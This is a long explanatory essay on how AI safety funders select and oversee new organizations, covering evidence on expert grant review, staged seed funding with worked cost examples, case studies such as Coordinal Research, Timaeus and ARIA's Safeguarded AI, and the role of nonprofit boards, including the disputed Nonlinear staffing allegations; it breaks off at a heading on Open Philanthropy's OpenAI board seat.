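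Ambitious Impact (AIM, 2024) listed outside reviews and major grants for six of the more than 40 charities it had started by then. GiveWell estimated that one of the six, the vaccination charity Suvita, was 23 times as cost-effective as giving cash, and recommended a $3.3 million grant. The vast majority of the other charities had only internal assessments. Six isn't a low number, since more than half of the charities were under two years old, but it is far from confirming that a third or more lead their fields.

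Savoie said that some funders he knew were far keener on the program's charities than on identical charities from elsewhere, and he thought the same was true of talented job applicants. The program's reputation therefore probably explains part of the gap between one third and one tenth. Its training, co-founder matching or seed grants may explain other parts. Because their approval brings money and staff, the program's reviewers could have a better record than other reviewers without being better judges. A fair test of the reviewers would need to keep their opinions from affecting what happens to the ventures.

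### Start-ups whose founders never saw the verdict

A mentoring program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came close to providing that test. *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) studied 652 early-stage ventures that joined the program between 2005 and 2012. A staff member wrote a short summary of each venture in a standard format, with little about the founders. An average of 144 experienced entrepreneurs and executives received each summary. They decided independently whether to volunteer as mentors, and about six usually did.

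The program gave each venture two to four mentors at the start, whether three people had volunteered or fifteen, and the founders never learned how many had. The number of volunteers therefore reflected what potential mentors thought of an idea, while giving the founders of a popular one little extra help and no extra encouragement.

The mentors' vote somewhat predicted which ventures would reach the market. About 22% of the ventures eventually had regular sales. Mentor interest one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between a typical idea and one in the top sixth, was associated with a chance 3.8 percentage points higher, or about 26%. A funder who had backed only the popular ideas would still have seen most of them fail.

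The experts' interest in a venture helped predict its success in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, especially when the venture already had a patent application or academic research behind it. Scott and colleagues found no evidence that it helped in consumer websites, business software or consumer products. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020), the published version of the study, used a narrower sample of 537 ventures and found the same difference between industries.

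More surprisingly, most of the predictive power came from mentors who had little or no experience in the venture's own industry. This doesn't show that expertise hurts, because only a few mentors had relevant experience for any given venture, and a large, varied group can cancel out its members' individual mistakes. If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging n opinions divides the random part of the error by √n. With a group of 144, the random error would be one-sixth as large as with the panel of four that judged the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's fellows. No AI safety funder could get 144 experts to read every application, and their errors would be correlated if it did. But having eight people spend ten minutes each on an application may be better than having one person spend eighty.

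It is hard to say which kind of start-up an AI safety organization resembles. A technical project that builds on a published result is like a medical device in that reviewers have something to examine. A campaign or training program is more like a consumer website, because it depends more on how people respond to it. If the analogy holds, reviewers will be least reliable at judging advocacy and policy work, where Kidd and 80,000 Hours both saw particular danger.

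### Two readings of the same research grants

The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Panels of scientists score each application, and the NIH converts the scores into percentiles, with 0 as the best. Two economists followed 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Since every project in the sample was funded, differences in their results couldn't come from whether they received funding.

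The study compared grants from the same panel and year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, previous grants, career stage and institution. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The panels had therefore noticed something about the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' résumés.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variation in results. Given one grant with citations above the median and one below, choosing the grant with the better score would identify the more cited one about 54% of the time, compared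 with 50% for a coin flip. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations at all.

Both findings can be true. The average grant in the full sample led to 291 citations, so a 15% reduction is about 43, but the standard deviation was 574, more than thirteen times as large. Over 100,000 grants, a difference of 43 citations is easy to detect and worth having, but it is almost impossible to see when choosing between two good applications. Removing the weaker grants also makes any remaining relationship harder to see, much as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players.

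Fang and colleagues accepted the general view that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. They suggested that panels identify the best fifth of applications and then choose among those by lottery or by the funder's priorities. *Research Funding*, which argues for a modified lottery, reports that two smaller studies, of more than 400 grants at one NIH institute and 1,492 at another, also found that scores predicted productivity poorly.

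The economists also found that reviewers were best at recognizing the most exceptional proposals. That may not help a funder worried about bad projects, because once the applicant's record was taken into account, grants with better scores didn't produce fewer papers in the least-cited fifth. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, but the NIH funded them anyway, usually because a staff member made an exception. These grants did better than their scores suggested. A funder that strictly follows its panel's ranking would miss such grants, though the staff may have chosen well partly because they made so few exceptions.

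### From predicting success to predicting harm

Citations and sales can't fall below zero, so they don't measure harm. A start-up that cheats its customers may have excellent sales, and a safety paper that helps companies build more powerful AI may collect thousands of citations. Reviewers who are good at recognizing influential work might therefore select the most harmful projects along with the most useful ones. The MIT and NIH studies don't test whether reviewers can tell the two apart.

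The difference between a rough sort and a fine ranking probably does carry over. Reviewers can notice that a plan is confused, that its founders don't understand the law they want to change, or that another group tried it and gave up. They are much less likely to know whether the proposal they rank eighth is better than the one they rank twelfth. It would make sense for them to spend more time looking for serious flaws and less time ordering the proposals near the cutoff. A lottery among the remaining proposals might then do little damage, provided that reviewers look for potential harm first, since a lottery by itself doesn't change the harmful share of the portfolio.

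AI safety funders also get much less feedback than the NIH does. In the opening example, reviewers who catch 80% of harmful projects let one through, and reviewers who catch 60% let two through. Nobody could tell those two panels apart by counting disasters among 77 or 78 grants, even if everyone agreed on what counted as a disaster. In AI safety, people often disagree about that or don't learn the outcome for ten years.

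A funder could still learn more than it does now by having every reviewer write down, before each decision, how likely the project is to do harm and how that harm would happen. Two years later, someone who hadn't taken part could check the funded projects and the rejected ones that went ahead on other money. Those rejected projects are the closest thing to a test of whether reviewers reject good projects. The test is imperfect because another funder chose to support them, but Sempere's method would take little enough work to apply to them.

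### Applicants who learn what reviewers reward

Expert review may become less accurate as applicants adapt to it. Kidd argued that the AI safety field could grow quickly without losing quality if funders and training programs kept their standards high. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and helped lead the Long-Term Future Fund through the rounds that Sempere studied, disagreed in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. He argued that people who feel wrongly excluded stay and learn to appear to have what evaluators look for, which makes every signal of talent less informative. At worst, he argued, organized groups try to damage the field's judgement to get in.

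Habryka compared this to what economists call a market for lemons, where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, as with used cars. He also mentioned elite universities, where a growing number of people press for easier admission and better grades. If he is right, the 80% catch rate in the opening example will fall as more money attracts more applicants who want it.

Kidd answered with figures from his own training program, MATS. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). It accepted all prospective mentors, the senior researchers who supervise participants, in summer 2022, but only 27% for its winter 2026 program. He said participants' technical ability had risen steadily, as measured by mentors' ratings, later jobs and a coding test, and that he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower the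 program's standards.

Habryka replied that a falling acceptance rate was "kind of the premise of the conversation", since he was worried about what happens when many more people want a place. He thought the typical participant had obviously become worse, and claimed that half of participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd said this was incorrect in his experience.

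Acceptance rates can't show how well a program selects people, because they also depend on how many of the applicants are suitable. Suppose 100 well-suited people and 200 unsuitable ones apply to a program that accepts 80% of the first group and 2% of the second. It admits 84 people, 95% of them well suited. A few years later the program is famous, and the same 100 suitable people apply alongside 2,200 unsuitable ones. An equally good selection process accepts 80 of the first group and 44 of the second. The acceptance rate has fallen from 28% to about 5%, but the well-suited share of participants has also fallen, to 65%. If the unsuitable applicants then learn to imitate the suitable ones and 4% of them are accepted instead of 2%, fewer than half of the participants are well suited.

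The numbers are invented, and the supply of suitable people may well have grown along with the applications. But the example shows that quality can fall while selection appears to become stricter, even if nobody is gaming anything. One commenter proposed roughly this explanation for MATS, saying that the early programs drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, which left fewer of them for later programs.

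The mentors' ratings are better evidence, because they come from people who worked with the participants for months. Habryka suspected that the ratings had risen because MATS had brought in mentors who mainly wanted machine-learning skill, and he asked for figures broken down by mentor. Kidd agreed that this was basically right, but he thought it was good that more mentors now cared chiefly about carrying out research. They partly agreed on the facts but disagreed about what makes a good participant. MATS may have become better at selecting for what it measures, while what Habryka cares about has become less common.

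Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth MATS programs guessed that the quality of participants had fallen slightly, with fewer who really impressed him, though the earlier group also had more who were very incompetent. A few people in the later group seemed never to have thought much about catastrophic risk, but most were very concerned about it.

All of this is about trainee researchers, and founders may find it easier to imitate a strong applicant. They can learn from successful applications how to describe a path to impact and which dangers to acknowledge, whereas a coding test has right answers. Habryka preferred founders who had already shown good strategic judgement by writing and publishing, or who had a mentor with such judgement. Several years of public work are much harder to fake than a two-page proposal. His preference also fits Sempere's impression that experienced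 recipients did better.

But a rule that favors experience also rejects some people who would have done well. Neel Nanda, a prominent AI safety researcher, argued in the same thread that founders generally need experience in the field first. Kidd reminded him that Nanda himself had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first asked him to be a mentor. Kidd said he now considered Nanda one of the field's most impactful mentors and would make the same bet again.

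## Does giving a small grant first limit waste and harm?

When reviewers can't tell whether an inexperienced founder will do well, a funder can stage the funding and use the first grant partly to find out.

Suppose a funder has ten proposals that each need $1 million. Two are good, but nobody knows which. Funding all ten costs $10 million, or $5 million per good project. The funder could instead give each project $150,000, check the results, and pay the remaining $850,000 only to those that pass. Suppose 90% of good projects and 25% of bad ones pass. The ten seed grants cost $1.5 million. On average, 1.8 good projects and 2 bad ones pass, and their remaining funding costs another $3.23 million. The total is $4.73 million, or about $2.6 million per good project.

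More generally, let n be the number of projects, G the number of good ones, F the full cost of each and s the seed grant. If a share g of good projects and a share b of bad ones pass, then

cost per good project = [n × s + (F − s) × (g × G + b × (n − G))] / (g × G)

The saving depends on how much a project can demonstrate with its seed grant. The table uses invented pass rates for three sizes of seed grant.

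| First grant | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Total cost | Good projects fully funded | Cost per good project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (no stages) | n/a | n/a | $10 million | 2 | $5.0 million |
| $50,000 | 30% | 30% | $3.35 million | 0.6 | $5.6 million |
| $150,000 | 90% | 25% | $4.73 million | 1.8 | $2.6 million |
| $400,000 | 95% | 20% | $6.1 million | 1.9 | $3.2 million |

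With a first grant of $50,000, no project can show anything useful, so good and bad projects pass the check at the same rate. The funder loses 70% of the good projects and pays more for each one it keeps than if it had skipped the check. With a first grant of $400,000, the check is slightly more accurate, but the improvement isn't worth the extra money.

### Harm during the seed stage

A review before the larger grant can't prevent harm that founders do with the first grant. A team with $150,000 can easily publish a paper that helps others build more dangerous AI, or antagonize officials a better-prepared group would have needed.

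Staging may even increase this kind of harm, because a funder who spends less on each project can start more of them. In the example, $10 million pays for ten projects without staging and about 21 with it. If 5% of projects do serious damage in their first six months, with or without staging, the expected number of harmful projects rises from 0.5 to about 1. The number of good projects also rises, from 2 to 3.8, so the cost per good project falls by nearly half while the early harm per good project stays about the same.

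A small first grant can do more to limit harm that grows with an organization's size. A local campaign that irritates people may be a nuisance, while a national one with the same message could set back a whole policy. But the funder has to look for harm when deciding whether to give more money. A tool that greatly speeds up AI research would pass most checks for progress, even though that speedup might be the reason to worry about it.

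### Evidence from US research grants

The best-measured evidence comes from the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which US government agencies fund small companies in two phases. In the period that the economist Sabrina Howell studied, a company could win about $150,000 for nine months of early testing. A company that had made progress could then apply for $1 million, paid over two years. The limits are now $305,000 and $2 million, according to Cohen et al. (2026).

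Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied applicants to the Department of Energy's part of the program. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and a separate office decided how many would win. On average, about ten companies applied and fewer than two won. The officials ranking them didn't know where the cutoff would fall, so the companies just above it should have been much like those just below it. Any later difference between the two groups was therefore probably due to the grant.

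*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier draft, covers 7,436 companies. Winning the small first grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. The effect was largest for the youngest companies.

Howell concluded that the money mattered because it paid for prototypes, rather than because investors took the award as a sign of quality. The officials' rankings didn't predict which companies would succeed, so a sensible investor had little reason to care about them. One winner, Oscilla Power, was developing a generator driven by ocean waves. It won a first grant in May 2011 to test its design, and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive credited the testing. This is close to how staged funding is meant to work, since reviewers couldn't pick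 the winners from their applications and a small grant produced evidence that other people could use.

The $1 million grants did much less. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports no measurable effect except a small increase in patents, weighted by how often they were cited. Almost 40% of the first-phase winners never applied for the second phase, and a disproportionate number of them had already raised venture capital. The rules also discouraged some strong companies, because applicants couldn't change their business strategy or be majority-owned by investors. The government was therefore choosing among companies that investors had mostly passed over. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* quotes Howell as recommending more one-time grants to small, young firms instead of fewer, large grants that support a firm through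 several stages.

The study supports the value of the first stage. It doesn't compare staged funding with giving $1 million at the start, because every company that got the large grant had already received a small one. An AI safety charity can't sell shares to investors, so its funder has less reason to fear that the best founders won't apply for a second grant. The rule against changing strategy seems a more relevant warning. If six months of work reveal a flaw in the plan, the founders should be able to fix it and still apply.

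Small grants don't always help, either. Howell and three colleagues studied a similar program in the US Air Force, which ran two kinds of competition side by side. Companies that won open competitions, where they proposed their own ideas, were more likely to get venture capital and to see the military adopt their technology. Winning a competition on a narrow topic set by the Air Force had no measurable effect. Part of the difference came from who applied, but the open awards helped more even among companies that had entered both kinds.

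Earlier studies of the national program also had conflicting results. Howell summarized two of them in slides presented at the National Academies. Josh Lerner found that early winners grew faster than similar companies, but only if they had no previous awards and were in regions with plenty of venture capital. Scott Wallsten found no effect on employment and concluded that the grants had replaced private research spending. Santoleri et al. say the more rigorous recent studies of research grants to companies have mixed results too.

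### What seed funders offer

AI safety founders can apply for sums similar to those first-phase grants. For a round in early 2025, Catalyze Impact described contributions of around $50,000 to $300,000 from its network of donors. BlueDot offers $20,000 to $200,000 for the first six to twelve months of a project in AI safety or biosecurity, according to its *Grants* page. Its 19 seed grants so far total $1.5 million, an average of about $79,000. Outside AI safety, Ambitious Impact gives its new charities up to $200,000, according to Giving What We Can.

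Some incubators invest instead. Austin (2026) announced *Surplus*, a three-month program for software start-ups that aim at the public good. Surplus invests $100,000 through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which the investor pays now and gets shares later. With a $2 million valuation cap, the investment buys about 5% of the company, or more if the company is worth less than the cap when it issues the shares. The *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* also offers $100,000, but with a $10 million cap, so it takes a much smaller share.

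Founders often want more than this. Catalyze Impact lists eleven organizations in its pilot, and at least five were seeking $400,000 or more, which is above the network's range. That isn't necessarily a problem, since a first grant only has to pay for enough work to justify a second. In its 2023 plan on Manifund, an online platform where donors fund projects, Catalyze aimed for at least 30% of the organizations to go on to raise more than $1 million within a year, which means at least four in a group of eleven.

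### Coordinal Research

One organization from the pilot, Coordinal Research, stopped after its seed funding. Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, who had separate plans to automate AI safety research, formed it together in early 2025. Before that, Mehta had been asking for $100,000 to cover six months, and Thibodeau for $400,000.

A funder had turned down both of their pitches at Catalyze. That April, someone from a co-working space put Mehta back in touch with the funder, and an email that took him about three hours to write changed the funder's mind. Coordinal raised about $125,000. Mehta's Manifund page lists six gifts, the largest $85,000, so the money didn't all come from one source. The founders had planned to start a charity but set up a company instead, and signed a SAFE for the full amount. If someone buys the company, the donors will get their share back in their Manifund accounts.

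In their pitch, Coordinal Research's founders were confident that they could persuade larger funders within three months, but that never happened. They applied for other grants without success, ran workshops, built competing prototypes and joined a second start-up program. They also worried about spending too much. Mehta and Thibodeau parted in October 2025. Mehta began working with another co-founder in November, and that pair separated in late January 2026.

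Mehta then made a last attempt on his own. He spent about $30,000 on computing over a month to improve his system's results on RE-Bench, a set of tasks in AI research engineering, and its average score almost tripled. His other project, an app that any researcher could use, went badly, and a friend who tried it in February couldn't work out the interface. Coefficient Giving had been talking to Mehta since December and was interested in seeing a budget. He asked for $1 million for a year. In April the foundation said no, citing his lack of research experience, and he put the organization into hibernation.

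Mehta concluded that a grant too small for the work may do more harm than good, because it keeps founders going without letting them succeed. More than half of the $125,000 had to go to computing and contractors, and the rest couldn't cover two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months. He wanted founders to have six to twelve months without having to think about fundraising.

He has a point about the founders' time, which the calculation at the start of this section leaves out. Mehta was doing three jobs at once, often unpaid, and estimated their combined market value at close to $1 million a year. A funder who counts only the $125,000 will underestimate the cost of the experiment.

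But the RE-Bench work took a month and cost about a quarter of the seed money. Mehta thought he should have done it six to ten months earlier and left the app alone. So $125,000 was too little to build the organization he wanted, but enough to produce a result he could show to funders. The $50,000 row in the table is a worse case, because the founders can't afford any useful test.

A larger first grant might also have wasted more money. AI companies and other developers released many of the features that Mehta was building, and his early system soon lost its advantage to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. A funder that had started with $1 million could have lost $875,000 more.

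Still, the seed stage didn't work quite as it should have. Coefficient Giving's stated reason for refusing was something that it could have learned from Mehta's résumé a year earlier. If a larger funder is going to insist on research experience whatever the first results look like, the founder needs to know that before he spends a year producing them. (The question of whether someone should have closed Coordinal sooner belongs with the evidence on shutting down weak projects.)

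### Organizations that grew from a seed grant

Timaeus did much more with a similar amount. It began as a six-month project to study how structure develops inside AI models during training. In August 2023, several people with budgets to give away through Manifund granted it about $143,000. When Timaeus announced its launch that October, the founders said they would try to raise $1 million to $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went as they hoped.

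Timaeus received larger grants later. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), its next grant was $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is backed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Coefficient Giving followed with grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organization that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

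Manifund treats this like an investment. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. On that basis, the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regranting program has spent in total.

However, the return is measured in money raised, whereas a start-up investor would want a company that someone could sell. The $160 million grant shows only that Coefficient Giving expects Resolution to do valuable research. The 20% share is also a guess. By Manifund's own count, about half of the founding team came from the UK's AI Security Institute, including the organization's leader, Geoffrey Irving. Timaeus does show that a small grant can lead to a much larger one after several rounds of work. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, said that the early money let the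 team start months sooner.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists other cases. Rob Long received $7,200 in 2023 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. ChinaTalk was a part-time publication with a budget of $35,000 a year when it received $38,000, and it now has five full-time staff. Neuronpedia got its first $2,500 for a game and later made tools that people at Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the inside of AI models.

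Manifund chose these as its best results while it was raising money, so they are weak evidence of how often seed grants succeed. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports 234 grants made through Manifund in 2025 alone. Fundraising totals from incubation programs don't show the success rate either, because a few successful organizations could account for most of the money. The more than 50 charities from Ambitious Impact's program have raised over $68 million between them, and participants in BlueDot's Incubator Week have raised more than $10 million in outside funding.

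In all these cases, different funders paid for different stages. This gives a new organization several chances at funding, but it gives funders less reason to pay for the first stage. A seed funder takes the greatest risk and gets nothing back if a larger funder takes over, so each may wait for the other. In a discussion of Manifund's post, one commenter suggested that the larger funder should repay the smaller one out of its own grant. Someone who gave $50,000 to a project that later received $500,000 could then use the $50,000 again.

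### ARIA's £18 million award

A British public agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), tried to plan both stages from the start. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program aims to give mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. In April 2025 ARIA announced that it would give £18 million to one non-profit, which could be newly created, to develop the machine-learning part. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set aside £1 million for a first phase. Up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people, would spend three and a half months writing a technical plan and designing the organization.

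ARIA wanted to give more teams time to prepare a serious proposal and to reduce the risk of the large award. Teams that hadn't received money in the first phase could still apply for the second. ARIA also warned that it might choose nobody.

The conditions were strict because the technology could be dangerous in the wrong hands. In its second call, that June, ARIA barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly, but allowed them to set up separate non-profits with their own boards. The new organization needed world-class cybersecurity and a diverse board whose only mission was to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. Applicants had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award. They had up to 40 pages for questions about the organization, but only ten for technical questions.

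This is one of the few staged plans in AI safety that deals directly with harm in the early months. The first phase paid for plans, and the dangerous research would begin only after ARIA had reviewed security and the board. A funder can use the same order on a much smaller scale, for example by paying a team to design a campaign and discuss it with experts before paying anyone to run it.

ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the program's director, David Dalrymple, explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought that many of the capabilities the new organization was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have selected no team. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the CTO replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA now lists that part of the program as cancelled.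 It has since put £22 million into its eight projects on using AI to prove that software and hardware are secure.

Staging the funding kept ARIA from committing £18 million to a plan its own director no longer believed in. But he changed his mind because of general progress in AI, not because of what the first-phase teams learned. ARIA would have learned the same thing by waiting, without paying anyone to design an organization. The process also took work from applicants, who had to write 30 to 50 pages for a full proposal.

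### When funders start with a large grant

Coefficient Giving has been moving away from starting with small grants. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking says that it wants to "bet big from the start" when it is confident in a team. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million for him to set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

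The foundation thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and a seed stage could take up one of them. In the worked example, staging still costs less per unit of good work unless the delay destroys almost half of a good project's value. That could happen to a project that has to influence a particular law or generation of AI models. Most research groups seem unlikely to lose that much by starting small, especially as the seed grant lets them begin some of the work at once.

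But the example also assumes that the funder's main constraint is money. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety this year, and it says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. In the example, staging requires ten more decisions and loses an average of 0.2 good projects. A funder with plenty of money and few grantmakers might reasonably pay $10 million for two good projects instead of $4.73 million for 1.8.

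That reasoning applies to waste, but not to projects that might do harm. An extra $5 million matters little to a foundation that gives away $1 billion, but a badly run national campaign could do serious harm. So a rich funder could skip staging for most research and keep it for projects whose possible damage grows with their budget.

Resolution's grant was large from the start, but part of its team had already worked for three years at Timaeus on smaller grants, which other funders had started. The grant is also staged. Resolution explains in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Those conditions should keep Resolution from holding money it can't use, but they don't depend on whether the first $108 million produces good research.

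## What can advisory boards, board seats and fiscal sponsors do?

After making a grant, a funder may hear little from the founders until they apply for more money. Advisory boards, board members and fiscal sponsors can monitor the organization in the meantime, but their powers vary widely.

| Overseer | What they see | What they can veto | Whom they can dismiss | What they can do if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
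| Advisory board | What the founders show them | Nothing | Nobody | Resign or speak out |
| Governing board | Any record they ask for | Any decision, by majority vote | The organization's head | Replace the head or close the organization |
| Funder with one board seat | What the other directors see | Nothing alone | Nobody alone | Persuade the other directors or refuse the next grant |
| Fiscal sponsor | The money in the sponsor's accounts | Payments that break the agreement or charity law | Project staff, if the sponsor employs them | Withhold money or end the sponsorship |

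A board that has all of these formal powers may never use any, and an adviser can still stop a project without them by persuading the founder.

### Nonlinear's advisers

Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz launched the Nonlinear Fund, later called Nonlinear, in 2021 to find, fund and incubate projects that would reduce risks from AI. They promised that a panel of advisers would vet their work for dangers in advance. The first five advisers were Jonas Vollmer, Spencer Greenberg, Alex Zhu, Robert Miles and David Moss. Vollmer had helped judge the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's fellows.

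Readers of the launch announcement asked how founders without a technical background would judge AI safety projects, and what harm Nonlinear itself might do. Woods replied that they would keep to non-technical projects for now and were recruiting machine-learning experts for a second panel. She also said she had dropped a project the year before because some experienced people were worried about it, although their arguments hadn't convinced her. Advice can work very well this way, but only while the founder keeps choosing to defer. Her example predates the panel, and Nonlinear doesn't seem to have published a list of ideas that its advisers rejected.

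The trouble that later became public concerned how Nonlinear treated its staff, not its choice of ideas. In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, Ben Pace (2023) described the experiences of two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe. They had lived and traveled abroad with Woods, Spartz and Spartz's brother Drew for several months in 2022. Pace reported that Nonlinear never legally employed them and that their regular cash pay was at most about $1,000 a month. He also said they depended on the founders for housing and company, and feared retaliation if they complained. He warned that he had sought out negative information and wasn't giving a balanced picture.

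Nonlinear (2023) disputed most of this in *Nonlinear's Evidence*. The founders replied that the $1,000 was a stipend on top of travel, food and housing, in a package worth about $70,000 a year, and that Chloe had a written contract. They said that Alice had lived elsewhere for two of her four months and had almost complete control of a $240,000 budget, including her own pay, and that Chloe's boyfriend had stayed with the group for two of her five months. They also questioned both women's reliability and said Pace had refused to look at their evidence. As for retaliation, they said Woods had warned Alice that if the attacks continued, Woods would give her own side, which would end Alice's career. They considered this a fair response to false accusations.

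Ozy Brennan, a blogger who read both accounts and all the appendices, found mistakes in each. For example, Pace had written that only Alice went through Nonlinear's incubation program, while Woods counted five people. Brennan also thought Woods had systematically misrepresented what Pace and Chloe had said. But the two sides agreed that Alice and Chloe were employees, housemates, friends and mentees of the same few people, and that most of their compensation came as travel and living expenses. Brennan didn't think the founders were evil or abusive, but concluded that they were very poorly suited to mentoring people and incubating organizations, and that giving them grants for such work would probably backfire.

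A panel that judges ideas would have had little chance of noticing any of this. Greenberg once stayed with the founders and both employees for a few days, but a guest of the founders wouldn't normally check the payroll, and an unhappy employee would have no particular reason to confide in him.

Pace learned of the complaints by chance in 2023, while screening visitors to a shared office where Woods had applied to spend a week. The references she listed were positive, but someone else told him that former employees felt taken advantage of, and a second person warned him on the day she arrived. By then both employees had been gone for more than half a year. Pace spent 100 to 200 hours investigating and published his findings that September.

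A governing board could have checked much of what he and Nonlinear later argued about in public. A director could have asked for the contracts and bank records, and talked to both employees while they still worked there. She might have sided with the founders on some points. She could also have insisted on separate housing or a proper salary before anyone quit. The advisers had no power to require either, even if they had known everything.

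### Why governing boards often do little

Many boards with the power to do this don't use it. Holden Karnofsky tries to explain why in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and was serving on four other boards when he wrote the essay. He describes a typical nonprofit board as three to ten people with other jobs who meet every few months, work through an agenda that the chief executive has mostly set, and approve what she proposes. They could fire her or dissolve the organization by majority vote, but they often know almost nothing about the organization.

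Karnofsky thinks a job goes well when one person has the power to do it, enough time, clear responsibility for the result, and something to lose if it goes badly. Of these, directors have only the power. Nobody has agreed which of them should examine the accounts or ask about staff, so each can assume that another is doing it. Shareholders can replace a company's board if it performs badly, but usually only the other directors can remove a nonprofit director. A company's board also knows that it should increase the company's value, while a nonprofit's directors may disagree about what counts as success.

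The last problem is worse in AI safety, where nobody can measure the risk that an organization is supposed to reduce. *How to structure a non profit board*, a collection of advice for founders, recommends defining success far more specifically than reducing existential risk from AI, or even reducing it through policy. A director can check a goal such as briefing forty legislative staff by June. If the goal is to make a catastrophe less likely, a confident founder can always argue that the charity has met it, and the director can't tell whether that is true.

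In *Who sets my org's agenda?*, the head of ALTER, a small nonprofit, writes that his board reviewed his plans and priorities for the following year and gave him real feedback, but mostly reacted to decisions he had already made. He wasn't complaining, and his experience on other small boards made him doubt that this was unusual.

Karnofsky wants directors to concentrate on a few matters they can't leave to the chief executive, rather than interfere in everything: her performance, who sits on the board, agreements that would reduce the board's powers, and risks that a future chief executive couldn't undo. On everything else, he wants them to offer advice and let her ignore it. He thinks a good director would get the chief executive replaced if, and only if, that would help the mission. He thinks celebrities and major donors often fail this test because they have little time or don't want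 a fight.

Directors also need a source of information besides the chief executive. One forum post, republished as audio on Nonlinear's own podcast, The Nonlinear Library, suggests that they interview junior staff, hold office hours or attend staff events. It also recommends holding some discussions without any staff in the room and having a system for excluding directors with a conflict of interest.

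Ambitious Impact, the incubator formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, draws its trustees from past participants who went on to found successful charities, according to its *Trustees' Annual Report* for the year to March 2024. These trustees know what the program is like for founders, have run organizations themselves, and can evaluate senior managers who would otherwise evaluate each other.

Alumni on an incubator's board are well informed but not very independent. Each owes part of their career to the program, and a charity's reputation may suffer if its incubator's does. People also move between the board and the staff. Devon Fritz resigned as a trustee on 10 September 2023 and became a senior manager three days later. Two people who had left senior management in July 2024 joined the board the following January, making up two of its five members. They probably understand the organization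 better than any outsider, but they may have to review decisions they made themselves. In a discussion of *Open board recruitment should be a norm*, an academic argued that effective altruist organizations should have some directors from outside the movement, including people with long experience of ordinary nonprofits. A board with two alumni and two such outsiders would lose little knowledge of the program.

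A new organization may also be one person's project, which makes the founder hard to replace. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay, one reader argued that the choice is often between keeping the founder and having a "zombie org that probably dies shortly". The same reader objected to calling the board the only check on a chief executive, since large funders of small organizations have enormous power and often investigate thoroughly. This is a fair correction for organizations that depend on one or two donors, but outside funders are a weaker check when a rich founder provides most of the money, as Spartz did at Nonlinear.

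*Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2017) found that reports of stolen or misused assets were less common among US charities that had audits, were monitored by lenders or government grantors, and kept management in-house. These results are correlations, and a careful charity may be more likely both to hire an auditor and to prevent theft. They also concern only the theft or misuse of assets, which is easier to define than bullying or a harmful campaign. Still, much of the apparent protection comes from outsiders who examine the accounts. A charity with $150,000 seldom has a lender and may not need an audit, so its funder or fiscal sponsor would have to examine its accounts instead.

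### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

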